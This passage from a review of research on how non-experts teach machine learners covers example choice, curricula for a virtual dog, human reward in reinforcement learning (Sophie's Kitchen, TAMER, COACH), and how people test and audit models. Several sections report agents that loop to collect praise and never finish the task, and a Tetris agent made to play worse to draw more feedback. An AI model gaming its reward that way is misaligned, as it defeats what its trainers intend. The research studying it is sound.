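The model predicts that people should start at the boundary when the objects have no irrelevant features. Zhu's slides report a second experiment that can test this, in which 32 people taught a rule about lines. The theory treats lines as having a single feature. The table uses the slides' own sorting of both experiments.

| Strategy | Graspability (31 people) | Lines (32 people) |
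|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0% | 56% |
| Extreme | 48% | 19% |
| Linear | 42% | 25% |
| Positive-only | 10% | 0% |

*The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) reports a later experiment that found much the same with prices. Workers on Mechanical Turk taught an imaginary robot that they would pay at most $19,000 for a car. In one condition, 38 people chose all the examples themselves. Twenty started with the ideal pair, in which $19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not. Twelve of those stopped there, and the other eight added examples that the robot did not need. One worker in the threshold task explained that a lower price would "show you can go down".

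Fifteen of the 38 people never gave enough examples to determine the threshold. (Cakmak and Thomaz have tried to prevent such failures by telling people how to teach.) When the computer chose the questions by repeated halving, it always needed 14 labels, but it found the threshold for everyone who labelled correctly. Giving fewer examples also saved little time. In a harder version with a price range instead of a threshold, people who chose their own examples took 56.5 seconds and people who answered the computer's questions took 63.

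These results support Khan and colleagues' prediction, but other differences between the tasks could explain them. Suh and colleagues told workers that the robot was looking for a price threshold, asked for as few examples as possible, and stressed that even one dollar over the limit was too much. The boundary was also exact. People may avoid examples they are unsure about, which would keep them away from the boundary of "graspable" but not from a limit of $19,000. An experiment could test this by giving people an exact boundary among objects with many irrelevant features. If they still started at the boundary, certainty would matter more than the number of features.

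Nobody appears to have repeated the graspability experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study, *What Makes a Good Example* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026), concerns which examples people choose, not the order they show them in. Twenty-four adults from a university participant pool imagined teaching trainees to recognise alien species, each of which varied gradually between two forms. When they could show only one member of a species, they picked the midpoint most often (26% of trials), although one in four picks was an endpoint. With two examples they most often chose the two ends, and with three they most often chose both ends and the middle. The number of examples people expect to give therefore affects which ones they choose. However, the participants imagined teaching people, and they may teach a machine differently.

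### Eight clicks on a map

Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, used a plane instead of a line and gave people feedback after every example. They showed 800 Mechanical Turk workers a practice map and then 12 more each, all divided into regions of three colours. Workers had eight clicks per map, and each click gave the algorithm one point and its colour. The software immediately retrained, drew its current boundaries over the map in black, and displayed the percentage of the map it classified correctly.

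Half the workers taught a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each pixel the colour of the closest taught point, and the other half taught a decision tree. In each half, 200 people saw dots where they had clicked and 200 did not. The instructions explained the goal but not how the algorithm worked. For comparison, the researchers simulated users who clicked at random.

People who taught the nearest-neighbour classifier with visible dots did no better than random clicking on the first of the 12 maps, but beat it on every map after that. Those who taught it without the dots did not clearly beat random clicking until the seventh map. People who taught the decision tree with visible dots beat random clicking from the start but did not improve significantly with practice. The nearest-neighbour group's margin over random clicking grew faster than the decision-tree group's and was larger from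 the third map onwards. The difference in improvement was statistically reliable but small.

Seeing the dots helped people more with the nearest-neighbour classifier than with the decision tree. Göpfert and colleagues suggest this is because the dots correspond directly to the nearest-neighbour model, though they did not investigate what makes one algorithm easier to teach than another. The nearest-neighbour boundary runs halfway between neighbouring dots of different colours, so a person can place it by clicking once on each side. The link between the dots and a decision tree's rules is less direct.

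Workers thus got better at teaching one algorithm without being given any explanation. It is harder to establish how much of this improvement came from feedback, because every group saw the boundaries and the score while practising. The dots were the only feedback that varied, and they raised scores for both algorithms. The researchers also collected no background information on the workers, so they could not confirm that their "naive users" were non-experts.

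Both algorithms retrain on all the points, so the same eight clicks produce essentially the same boundaries in any order. Order matters here only because people see the effect of one click before choosing the next. The researchers recorded the sequence of clicks but analysed only the scores, from which we can't tell whether people began in the middle of a region or at its edge.

### Curricula for a virtual dog

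For more complex tasks, a person may have to decide which skills an agent should learn first. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of these learning sequences, or curricula, found "very limited work" on how non-experts design them. The main exception is *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks* (2018), by Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues.

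Peng and colleagues used a virtual dog that had to learn the command "move the bag to the yellow room" in a house with five rooms and three objects. It learned what words meant from a simulated trainer's rewards and punishments. Participants on Mechanical Turk chose practice tasks, in any order and number, from 16 simpler houses and a list of commands that did not include the target command. Each participant watched the dog train on the chosen tasks and then had to revise the curriculum at least once. The researchers excluded 15 of the 95 participants, mostly for rushing, and analysed the first and last curricula of the other 80.

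The researchers counted the rewards and punishments the dog needed to learn the target task. It needed fewer after a human-designed curriculum than without practice. When the count included the practice tasks, the curriculum reduced the total only if the simulated trainer gave reliable feedback on half of the dog's actions.

Peng and colleagues also compared the human curricula with 800 random ones. The human curricula led to faster learning of the target task but needed more feedback in total. This may be partly because they were longer, with an average of 3.4 tasks compared with 2.5 for the random ones. In the researchers' simulations, longer random curricula always sped up learning of the target task.

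The choice of tasks gives better evidence of skill. In 72.5% of the human curricula, more than half of the commands mentioned a bag or the yellow room, compared with 55.8% of the random ones. The dog learned faster from the human curricula that concentrated on these ideas. Participants also favoured the simplest houses and those most like the target. Reversing the menu layout did not significantly change which houses they chose, so they were probably not just picking whatever came first on the screen.

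Peng and colleagues believe that "savvy participants" add one complication at a time and build on earlier tasks. The published counts show which houses people included, but not in what order. The researchers also did not train the dog on the same tasks in a different order, so their results cannot separate the benefit of a good sequence from that of well-chosen tasks.

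## How do people train an agent with reward and punishment?

The virtual dog in Peng and colleagues' study of curricula got its rewards and punishments from a simulated trainer. Real trainers are less predictable, and this matters because of how such an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, its situation (called the state) changes, and it receives a number called the reward. The algorithm looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that brings the most reward in total. Later reward counts for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a series of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is worth

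r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 on the third step therefore adds about 0.9. A programmer normally writes the reward rule in advance. When a person gives the rewards instead, as evaluative feedback, the algorithm may learn something the person didn't mean to teach.

### Sophie's Kitchen

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, earned a reward of −1 and sent Sophie back to the start. Sophie learned through Q-learning, which estimates the total reward each action will lead to and usually picks the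 action with the highest estimate.

Participants could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to link the reward to it, but they were told that they could not tell Sophie what to do. The algorithm ignored these clicks, which the researchers recorded only to learn what people were trying to communicate. Participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, so probably not all of them were non-experts. All but one participant taught Sophie the task.

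On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already gave more praise than punishment in the first quarter of the session, before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's improvement can't fully explain the imbalance. Some said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. Q-learning adjusts its estimates after a punishment, but Sophie did not visibly react. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

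People also used reward to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it stood empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf is not progress on the task, so they were presumably asking Sophie to pick it up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their rewards for objects to the object Sophie had last used. Many said in the interviews that they had meant these rewards as guidance.

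Which object a participant rewarded made no difference to the algorithm, which applied the reward to Sophie's last action. If Sophie had just put down the eggs when a participant praised the bowl, the praise counted towards putting down the eggs. Many participants stopped rewarding particular objects as the session went on, and many reported that these rewards "did not seem to be working".

Thomaz and Breazeal then gave guidance its own channel in a second paper with the main title *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). In the design that Thomaz and colleagues had proposed, the left mouse button still sent feedback, while a right-click pointed to an object. The algorithm then tried to choose an action involving that object. Amershi and colleagues report that the agent learned significantly better with guidance. According to *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers*, people who had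 a separate button for encouragement were less likely to use the evaluation channel to motivate the agent, so their ratings were closer to what the algorithm assumed.

Guidance also helped a physical robot. In *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* (Thomaz and Cakmak, 2009), nine people helped a robot called Leonardo explore a puzzle box with a button, a slider and a switch. With their help, the robot first reached one of the goals after 3.56 actions on average, compared with 11.2 when it explored alone. People could suggest actions and direct the robot's attention as well as give feedback, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of any one kind of help. The robot also learned fewer tasks with a teacher (7.55 on average, compared with 10.4 alone), because people concentrated on the ones they wanted.

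Telling an agent what to do may also suit people better than grading its actions. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared people who judged an agent's last action with people who recommended its next one. Those who recommended actions gave more accurate advice and were willing to help for longer.

### When praise sends an agent in circles

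A bias towards praise can do worse than slow the learning down. Suppose a dog stands three steps from its kennel, and reaching the kennel ends the task. The trainer gives +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, and the discount factor is 0.95. Walking straight to the kennel is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² ≈ 2.9

Stepping forward and back forever earns +1 on every other step, which is worth

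1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10.3

Even when a trainer praises only correct steps towards home, an agent that maximises total reward will never arrive, because arriving would end the praise.

Whether the loop is worth more than walking straight to the kennel depends on the discount factor. Below about 0.755, the loop is worth less because future praise counts for so little. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, so this particular loop would have been slightly worse than finishing (2.29 against 2.31).

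The trainer could break the loop by punishing each step back with −1, which lowers its value to about 0.5. The trainer could also make the last reward nearly ten times as large as the others and leave those unchanged. Both remedies are easy, but the trainer first has to realise that praise for good steps is the problem.

Amershi and colleagues report that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone found the same bias towards praise in their experiments, and showed that it leads many agents to avoid the goal. This happens when the agent values long-term reward and reaching the goal ends the task. The usual solution had been to make agents pursue only immediate reward from the trainer. In 2013 Knox and Stone produced an algorithm that could learn from long-term human reward, and its agents behaved more appropriately in unfamiliar states than those that pursued only immediate reward.

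### Praise as a verdict on the last action

The best-known short-sighted method is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built on the idea that feedback already contains a judgement about the future. Someone who praises a chess move has considered where it will lead, so the agent has no need to add up later rewards. TAMER learns to predict the feedback h that a person would give for action a in state s, and then takes the action with the highest prediction, Ĥ(s, a). After each piece of feedback, it moves the prediction by a fraction of the error:

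error = h − Ĥ(s, a)

TAMER would predict a reward of +1 for a step toward the kennel and 0 for a step back, so it would walk to the kennel.

The method also has to allow for human reaction time. If an agent acts several times a second, a trainer's key press may be a response to any of its last few actions. TAMER spreads the credit over those actions according to how long people usually take to respond, and assumes that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds.

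Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for praise and another for punishment. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. The instructions for non-programmers, included in the supplementary material, mentioned about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. The model was a weighted sum of board features. By the third game, agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. A method that learned from the game's score cleared about five lines by then and needed 120 games to reach its peak of 50. Other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

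In a second task, 19 people taught a simulated car to rock back and forth until it had enough momentum to climb out of a valley. The four without a background in computer science trained it as well as the other 15, or marginally better, but four people are too few to show that the background makes no difference.

These results show that an agent can learn quickly if it treats feedback as a judgment of its last action, but not that people intend it that way. If they did, they should give about the same feedback for the same action in the same state throughout training.

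### Praise as a comparison with earlier behaviour

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this on Mechanical Turk with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it behaved accordingly for two rounds. A bad dog walked through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The paper does not give the number of participants.

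| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the detour's first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step therefore earned praise from people who had seen a bad dog and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

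Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the total expected from following the current policy from state s. Suppose the three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle route's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is +5 for a dog that always takes the worst route and −5 for a dog that always takes the best.

Advantage only partly matches the data. The alright dog was already taking the middle route, so repeating that detour had an advantage of 0, but people punished it. On average they rated it even lower than the good dog, though that difference was not significant. Perhaps they were punishing a lack of progress. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the agent's history, but not that people calculate anything like an advantage.

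MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Any positive feedback makes the recent action more likely, any negative feedback makes it less likely, and the size of the change depends on the size of the feedback. COACH avoids a failure of TAMER, in which a reward can work as a punishment. The researchers used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot to stay still near a ball, giving it many rapid rewards that added up to a large value. When they later gave it a single reward for staying, the robot moved off, because the reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted and the error was therefore negative.

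The robot learned all five test behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and three of them with TAMER. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used strategies that COACH supports, so this comparison does not show which method would suit a non-expert.

### Praise as a message

A third possibility is that feedback is a form of communication. Parents who give a child sweets for using the toilet may want the child to conclude that using the toilet is right, not merely that it is a good way to get sweets. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) used reward loops to test whether people intend their feedback as an incentive or as communication. Loops let a learner earn more reward by leaving the task unfinished, so a teacher who wants to provide incentives should avoid them, while one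 who only wants to signal which actions are correct has no reason to worry about them.

In the first experiment, 39 people on Mechanical Turk rated single steps by 24 different dogs, using a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. The dogs had to follow a path around a garden to a house. Participants also said which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback. Judged by these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would enjoy repeating. One possible loop took the dog three steps along the path and then back through the garden to the start. Each step could earn from −1 to +1, and participants' ratings for this loop added up to +1.20 on average. Another 80 people used scales with either only physical or only spoken rewards and punishments, and the results were much the same.

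People also kept rewarding the learner when it failed. In three further experiments, each with 180 participants, people trained either a learner that maximised reward or one that treated feedback as evidence about the behaviour they wanted. The second kind of learner starts with a list of possible target behaviours and updates the probability of each one, π*, after seeing the history of feedback:

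P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(feedback | actions, π*)

If the teacher praises a step towards the house, target behaviours that include that step become more likely. Participants taught these learners the whole task. The reward-maximising learners mostly learned to stay on the path, but often looped there collecting praise instead of going into the house. Reducing praise for steps along the path would have removed the loop, but participants did not reduce it more for these learners than for the others.

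In simulations, a teacher who punished wrong steps and rewarded only the final one could train every kind of learner, so the task itself was not the obstacle. The result also held in the one experiment of the three that used a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog. The child had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

This is strong evidence that ordinary reward maximisation is a poor way to interpret human feedback. It is weaker evidence that feedback is better interpreted as communication than in the way TAMER interprets it, because Ho and colleagues did not test a learner that pursues only immediate praise. Such a learner would also ignore the loop if people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones.

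Another experiment gives some reason to doubt the communicative account. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had students give feedback to a Tetris agent, telling 27 that the agent was learning from their feedback and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. If feedback is a message to a learner, people should give it differently when they think the agent isn't learning. The two groups hardly differed in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents learned. However, the critics may have been addressing an imagined player, and the algorithm may have been insensitive to differences in the feedback.

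People seem to treat punishment as a message when they are the ones being punished. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing.

### Differences between trainers, and what silence means

Averages hide large differences between people. Ho and colleagues grouped their 39 participants by how they rated the dogs' steps and found two main types. Fifteen people praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded the dog for being on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. The remaining eight fell into several smaller groups.

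Eleven of the 16 had mentioned reaching the house when they described the goal beforehand, so the group had not simply misunderstood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that the 16 may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the rest of the task. Their feedback would be hard for any of these learners to use, because they rated a step back along the path about as highly as a step forward.

Trainers also differ in what they mean when they give no feedback. Robert Loftin and colleagues found that silence from some trainers suggests approval, while from others it suggests an error. TAMER and COACH learn nothing from silence. TAMER ignores it because a silent trainer may not be paying attention or may have left.

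Suppose one trainer praises 90% of correct actions but punishes only 20% of wrong ones. Silence then follows 10% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it was right after a silence is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

Another trainer praises 20% of correct actions and punishes 90% of wrong ones, and so stays silent after 80% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones. By the same calculation, the probability that an action was correct when this trainer stays silent is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. An agent with information about which kind of trainer it has could learn from every action that gets no feedback.

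Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, SABL, can estimate this from experience. As MacGlashan and colleagues describe it, the model has adjustable values for how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. If a trainer usually stays silent when the agent repeats an action that earlier praise has marked as correct, silence probably means approval. MacGlashan and colleagues object that SABL assumes feedback does not depend on the agent's current behaviour. A trainer who praises a new skill at first and then takes it for granted would break that assumption, because the meaning of silence changes during training.

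### How feedback changes during training

MacGlashan and colleagues note that in several earlier studies, trainers gave less feedback as training went on. People may stop praising what the agent has already learned, or they may just get tired. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped by the end of the fifth game and said they did not think they could make the agent play any better.

Rewards can also shrink over time. In two of Ho and colleagues' experiments, people trained a dog that was preprogrammed to improve whatever feedback they gave. They had to rate every step, so they could not stop giving feedback, but their rewards for correct steps shrank from day to day. In the experiment with 37 people, the ratings still gave the loop through the garden a positive net reward (+0.67 on average) after two days of perfect behaviour. In the other, with 41 people, the loop's average value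 was no longer clearly above zero after seven perfect days. People still rewarded individual correct steps, though, so they had not switched to rewarding only the finished task.

In Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, the rate of feedback rose over the first three quarters of the session, and participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action. Thomaz and colleagues had expected the rate to fall. They suggest that people gave more feedback once they realised that it worked. Sophie's progress was hard to see until an attempt failed and a new one began, and participants described a robot that learned in "stages". The difference from Tetris may also arise because Sophie's trainers ended the session when they were satisfied, whereas a Tetris agent could go on playing after its trainer had stopped giving feedback.

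Knox and colleagues tried to keep trainers involved by changing how the agent behaved. In a second Tetris experiment, one version of the agent chose moves it rated as worse whenever the trainer's feedback became less frequent. People gave this agent more feedback overall, which provided more examples to learn from. It was unclear how this affected how well the agents finally played.

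## How do people test a model, repair it and decide it is finished?

People who train an agent with rewards test it just by watching it act, but people who train a classifier have to decide to test it, choose the inputs and interpret the results. The crowdworkers who photographed household objects tested their models with photos that varied even less than their training photos. They were following a researcher's instructions and had little use for the result, so people who build a model because they want one might be more careful.

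### Building a model for one's own use

Yang and colleagues interviewed 14 non-experts, including a botanist, an artist who makes wearable robots and several software engineers. Each described step by step what they had tried to build and how it went. The study also included ten consultants, machine learning specialists whom some of the non-experts had hired, and 98 survey respondents, who described a recent project in their own words.

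Many of these non-experts had some data and wondered what machine learning could do with it, and most did not start with a problem they had to solve as accurately as possible. They treated the algorithm as a box that takes in data and gives back predictions and a score. They adjusted things until the score was good enough, or changed their goal if it never was. Almost all used percentage accuracy as their only measure of success, and some put their models to use once the figure "looked good". None mentioned overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on other data.

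Most non-experts knew only one way to repair a model: adding more data. If that failed, they tried a more complex model, and some then turned to deep learning. None of the 112 people reported removing or simplifying a feature. One survey respondent wrote, "Feature is magic". The consultants started with a simple model and changed one component at a time, so they knew the cause when something broke.

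Adding data works when the teaching set lacks some kind of input, as it did when the kitchen lamp changed the colour of the two spices. More data of the same kind will not help if the labels are wrong, or if the features don't capture the difference between the categories. Removing a feature can also be quicker. In the first round with the jars, deleting the darkness of the background would have left only yellowness, and the person would not have needed a single new photo. (A neural network that computes its own features offers no such list to delete from.)

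All but one of the 98 survey respondents could program, and nobody named coding as an obstacle. Non-experts tended to adapt working examples they found online, usually without learning why the examples were built that way. Nearly half of the survey respondents had tried only one algorithm.

The way participants were recruited explains some of this. Yang and colleagues found their interviewees through the teams behind four commercial machine learning services, and then through those interviewees' contacts. They advertised the survey on two Reddit boards for machine learning hobbyists and on mailing lists at a large technology company and two universities. These channels reach people who already have tools, enthusiasm or money for a consultant. They are unlikely to reach a shopkeeper who would like a model but doesn't know where to begin, so we can't infer from the study how many non-experts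 in general can program.

This bias probably affects the findings about testing less, since people with less technical experience are unlikely to know more about overfitting than software engineers do. However, someone who did check for overfitting might not have thought to mention it when answering an open question. The paper also gives no counts for "most" and "almost all".

All 14 interviewees said they had no doubt that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than their consultants did. The consultants thought this trust came from helping to build the models, but only an experiment could test that explanation.

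### Why a high score can mislead

Suppose that 5 of every 100 messages sent to an office are urgent. A model that labels every message as not urgent is 95% accurate but useless, because it misses all five urgent ones. A second model finds four of the five but also wrongly flags eight other messages as urgent.

| | Never says "urgent" | Sometimes says "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages found | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
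| False alarms | 0 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 91% |
| Time lost | 300 minutes | 68 minutes |

In the last row, each missed urgent message counts as an hour lost and each false alarm as a minute lost. Anyone who compares only the accuracies will choose the worse model.

A score can also mislead when a model is tested on the same examples it was taught. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar example in its teaching set. Suppose someone teaches it 100 different messages labelled by coin toss, then tests it on the same 100. The most similar example to each message is the message itself, so the classifier gets every label right. It would get only about half right on new messages labelled by coin toss, because the labels have no pattern to learn. A perfect score on the teaching set is therefore no evidence that this classifier generalises well.

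The usual remedy is to test the model on examples it did not train on. Cross-validation does this without new examples. The software divides the 100 messages into ten groups, trains a model on nine and tests it on the tenth. It repeats this until it has tested on each group once, then averages the ten scores. With the coin-toss labels, the average would be around 50%.

Cross-validation still can't reveal a fault that all the examples share. With the first 20 photos of the jars, the classifier would have scored 100% but failed at the stove, because the photos the software set aside for testing had the same backgrounds as the rest.

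### Musicians who try their models out

Users of Wekinator, the software for building gesture-controlled instruments, can run cross-validation or make a gesture and see or hear what the model does. In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) studied how three groups of users chose between the two. Seven composers helped refine the software over ten weekly meetings while making new instruments, in which a neural network turned their movements into settings for a synthesiser. Twenty-one undergraduates, most of whom knew little about machine learning, each built a gesture classifier and an instrument for a course. A professional cellist trained eight classifiers to recognise bowing gestures from sensors in her bow.

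The composers never used cross-validation. The students used it once per task on average and tried the model directly 4.8 times. The cellist averaged 1.8 cross-validations and 5.4 direct trials, many of them because the researchers had asked her to try and rate every version. She found cross-validation useful for comparing algorithms on the same examples because it took only about a second.

Her ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, often did not match the cross-validation scores. The researchers compared the two for the six classifiers she had trained at least three times. For bowing speed and articulation, versions with higher scores tended to get higher ratings (correlations of 0.65 and 0.93). For the other four, versions with higher scores tended to get lower ratings (correlations from −0.44 to −0.74).

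Correlations based on so few versions are unstable, but the researchers could see in the data what had gone wrong. In one early teaching set, every example of one category had the wrong label. The algorithm learned the wrong labels easily, so the model scored well but was useless. In other cases the cellist had probably changed something else along with the gesture she was teaching, such as which string she played. This gave the model a false cue, like the black stove behind the curry. She found the problems by playing, fixed them, and eventually gave all four classifiers a 10.

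Playing also showed her where the errors fell and how much they mattered. She minded less about mistakes that a human cellist might easily make. As her bow moved from one end towards the middle, she wanted the label to switch only once, and cared less about exactly where it switched. A label that flickers barely lowers the accuracy but could trigger the wrong sound several times in a performance. She also watched a display of the model's confidence and complained when the model was only slightly more confident in the correct label than in another. Some of the composers' goals could not be scored against a correct answer, because the composers hoped that gestures between the ones they had taught would produce sounds they had not imagined.

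Trying out the model taught people to give better examples. Ten of the students said they had learned to express their intentions more clearly in their examples. One found it crucial to tilt the motion sensor all the way instead of halfway. Some gave each category about the same number of examples, which nobody had taught them to do. The evidence is what the students wrote in a graded assignment, so it shows what they believed had improved.

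The cellist varied the string, bow speed and bow position as much as possible for gestures she knew were easy to classify. For difficult gestures, she first kept these constant across all the categories. Both approaches avoid false cues, but with the second, a model trained on one string may not work on the others until she adds examples of them.

Trying the models out directly suited these musicians unusually well because they were teaching them to recognise their own movements, could produce a new test in a second, and would use the result themselves. They could also change their gestures to suit the model, whereas people who sort email can't ask their correspondents to write differently. Twelve students changed their minds about which gestures to use, either because the first ones failed or because the model did something unexpectedly useful with a new one.

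### Choosing a few predictions to check

Someone who uses software to sort incoming messages by topic may have thousands of predictions to check, and may be the only person who knows which are right. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) looked for ways to choose the few predictions that the user should check. Earlier research on spreadsheets suggested that people are willing to check perhaps fewer than ten cases. If a classifier is 80% accurate, a user who checks ten random messages will find only about two errors.

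Groce and colleagues proposed three ways of putting likely errors at the top of the list:

- CONFIDENCE starts with the predictions that have the lowest probability. A message with a 52% probability of being about cars comes before one with 99%.
- COS-DIST uses cosine distance, a measure of how much two texts differ in their words, to find messages unlike those in the teaching set.
- LEAST-RELEVANT looks for messages that contain few of the words that best predict a topic.

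The researchers first ran automated experiments on data with known answers, using several learning algorithms. The best methods selected sets of 5 to 25 predictions in which 80% were wrong, even though the classifier was right 80% of the time. A set of 25 would therefore contain 20 errors, compared with about five in a random selection. The researchers then gave real users a prototype that showed each message with its predicted topic and a pie chart of the classifier's confidence, and let them mark the topic right or wrong. The methods helped these users test a classifier quickly, and their ranking broadly matched the automated results.

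Groce and colleagues call errors made with high confidence "surprise failures". These may be the most important errors to find, because they can point to a deeper problem in the teaching set. A list that starts with the least confident predictions puts them at the bottom. Two of the methods found them, so users would benefit from checking predictions chosen in more than one way.

Users can't judge how accurate a model is from a list of predictions chosen to show its errors. Someone who marks 20 of 25 predictions wrong may conclude that the classifier is hopeless, even if it is right four times out of five overall. The list is useful for deciding what to repair, but the user also needs a random sample to decide whether the model is good enough.

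### Changing a picture or sorting the captions

People testing an image model can alter an image as well as choose one. Sanchez, Kalamara and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring people's testing strategies in ML-based image classification*, studied how people run such tests. A related experiment the same year concerned auditing, in which people look for harmful patterns in a system someone else built. Mohammadzadeh, Françoise and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, asked 60 people to look for gender bias in a model that captions images.

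Each participant used one of three interfaces: a basic version, one that added a tool for masking parts of an image, or one that added a tool for filtering the captions. Masking let people test particular visual cues. For example, if a caption calls someone in a kitchen a woman, the tester can cover the stove and see whether the word changes. Filtering revealed broader differences in the language the model used for men and women, which no single image could show.

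Mohammadzadeh and colleagues found that the interface affected what people noticed and how they interpreted the model's behaviour. The faults users report therefore depend partly on the tool they used. Two people who disagree about whether a model is biased may simply have run different tests. The participants could not retrain the captioning model, so the experiment covers how people find faults but not how they repair them.

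*WeAudit* (2025) addresses another limit of testing alone with a system in which users investigate, discuss and report possible harms from image generators. Over three weeks, 45 people used it to audit the generator Stable Diffusion.

### Can software make beginners more rigorous?

Other tools are designed to guide the whole experiment. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (Detjen, Finster and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these tools on 18 people, most of them students with technical backgrounds. Participants had to know some Python and the basics of machine learning, so they were beginners, but most knew too much to count as non-experts.

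In the first experiment, participants planned a model to predict strokes from patient records in which the researchers had planted traps. One column recorded whether the patient was alive three months after a stroke, and it was blank for everyone who had not had one. A model that uses this column can identify the stroke patients without learning anything about risk. It would still pass cross-validation, because the column reveals the answer in every group of records. The researchers also copied 100 records, so the same patient could appear in both the training and test data.

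Participants first planned their experiment with any help they liked, including ChatGPT. They then revised the plan with mlguide, a tool that ranks methods using evidence from the literature. Their average score for choosing the right steps and putting them in order rose from 5.67 to 7.78. Their answers about details, such as how to split the data and measure success, did not improve significantly.

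Everyone used mlguide second, so some of the gain may have come from having another 25 minutes to review the same plan. With only 18 participants, the study could also easily have missed a modest improvement where it found none. Detjen and colleagues calculated that 16 people would be enough to detect a small effect (0.3 standard deviations), but a paired comparison needs about 90 to do that reliably.

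The second tool, AI Sandbox, lets people assemble an experiment from visual blocks without writing code. It makes them split the data before other steps, which helps keep test records out of training. The same participants found it more stimulating than Google Colab, a website for writing and running code (1.28 against 0.16 on a scale from −3 to 3), but they didn't find it less work. The study measured participants' experience of the tools, so we don't know whether AI Sandbox leads people to build sounder models.

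Software can enforce a split, but someone has to specify whether a missed stroke is worse than a false alarm. Yang and colleagues proposed a way to get this information from non-experts, which they called "test-driven machine teaching". Before training, the user picks examples that the model must get right, and the software warns them if, say, all the examples belong to one category. After training, the software shows the result for each example. A user who had picked a few urgent messages would see at once that the 95% accurate model missed them all. The researchers did not test the idea, and it would not cover situations that the user had not thought of, such as lamplight in the kitchen.

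### When is a model good enough?

Most people Yang and colleagues studied considered a model finished when its accuracy seemed "good enough". Others gave up when the model stopped improving and they could not see why. Some had main goals other than accuracy. The manager of a mortgage website wanted to know why customers abandoned their applications, and could learn something from which features predicted abandonment. The artist needed a model that worked well enough to demonstrate a wearable robot.

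In experiments, people also stop for reasons that have little to do with the model. The Tetris trainers stopped when they thought they could teach the agent nothing more, but crowdworkers may just want to be done. In *Image-to-Text Translation for Interactive Image Recognition* (2023), 20 non-experts could finish each task when they felt they had annotated enough images, with a limit of 20 minutes. When a session runs to the limit, we cannot tell when the person would have been satisfied.

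Stopping as soon as the score looks good makes the score less trustworthy. Suppose someone trains ten versions of a model, each really 80% accurate, and tests them all on the same 20 photos. If the versions make their errors independently, there is about an even chance that at least one of them gets 19 or more photos right. The person keeps that version and believes it is 95% accurate. Testing it on new photos would correct the mistake.

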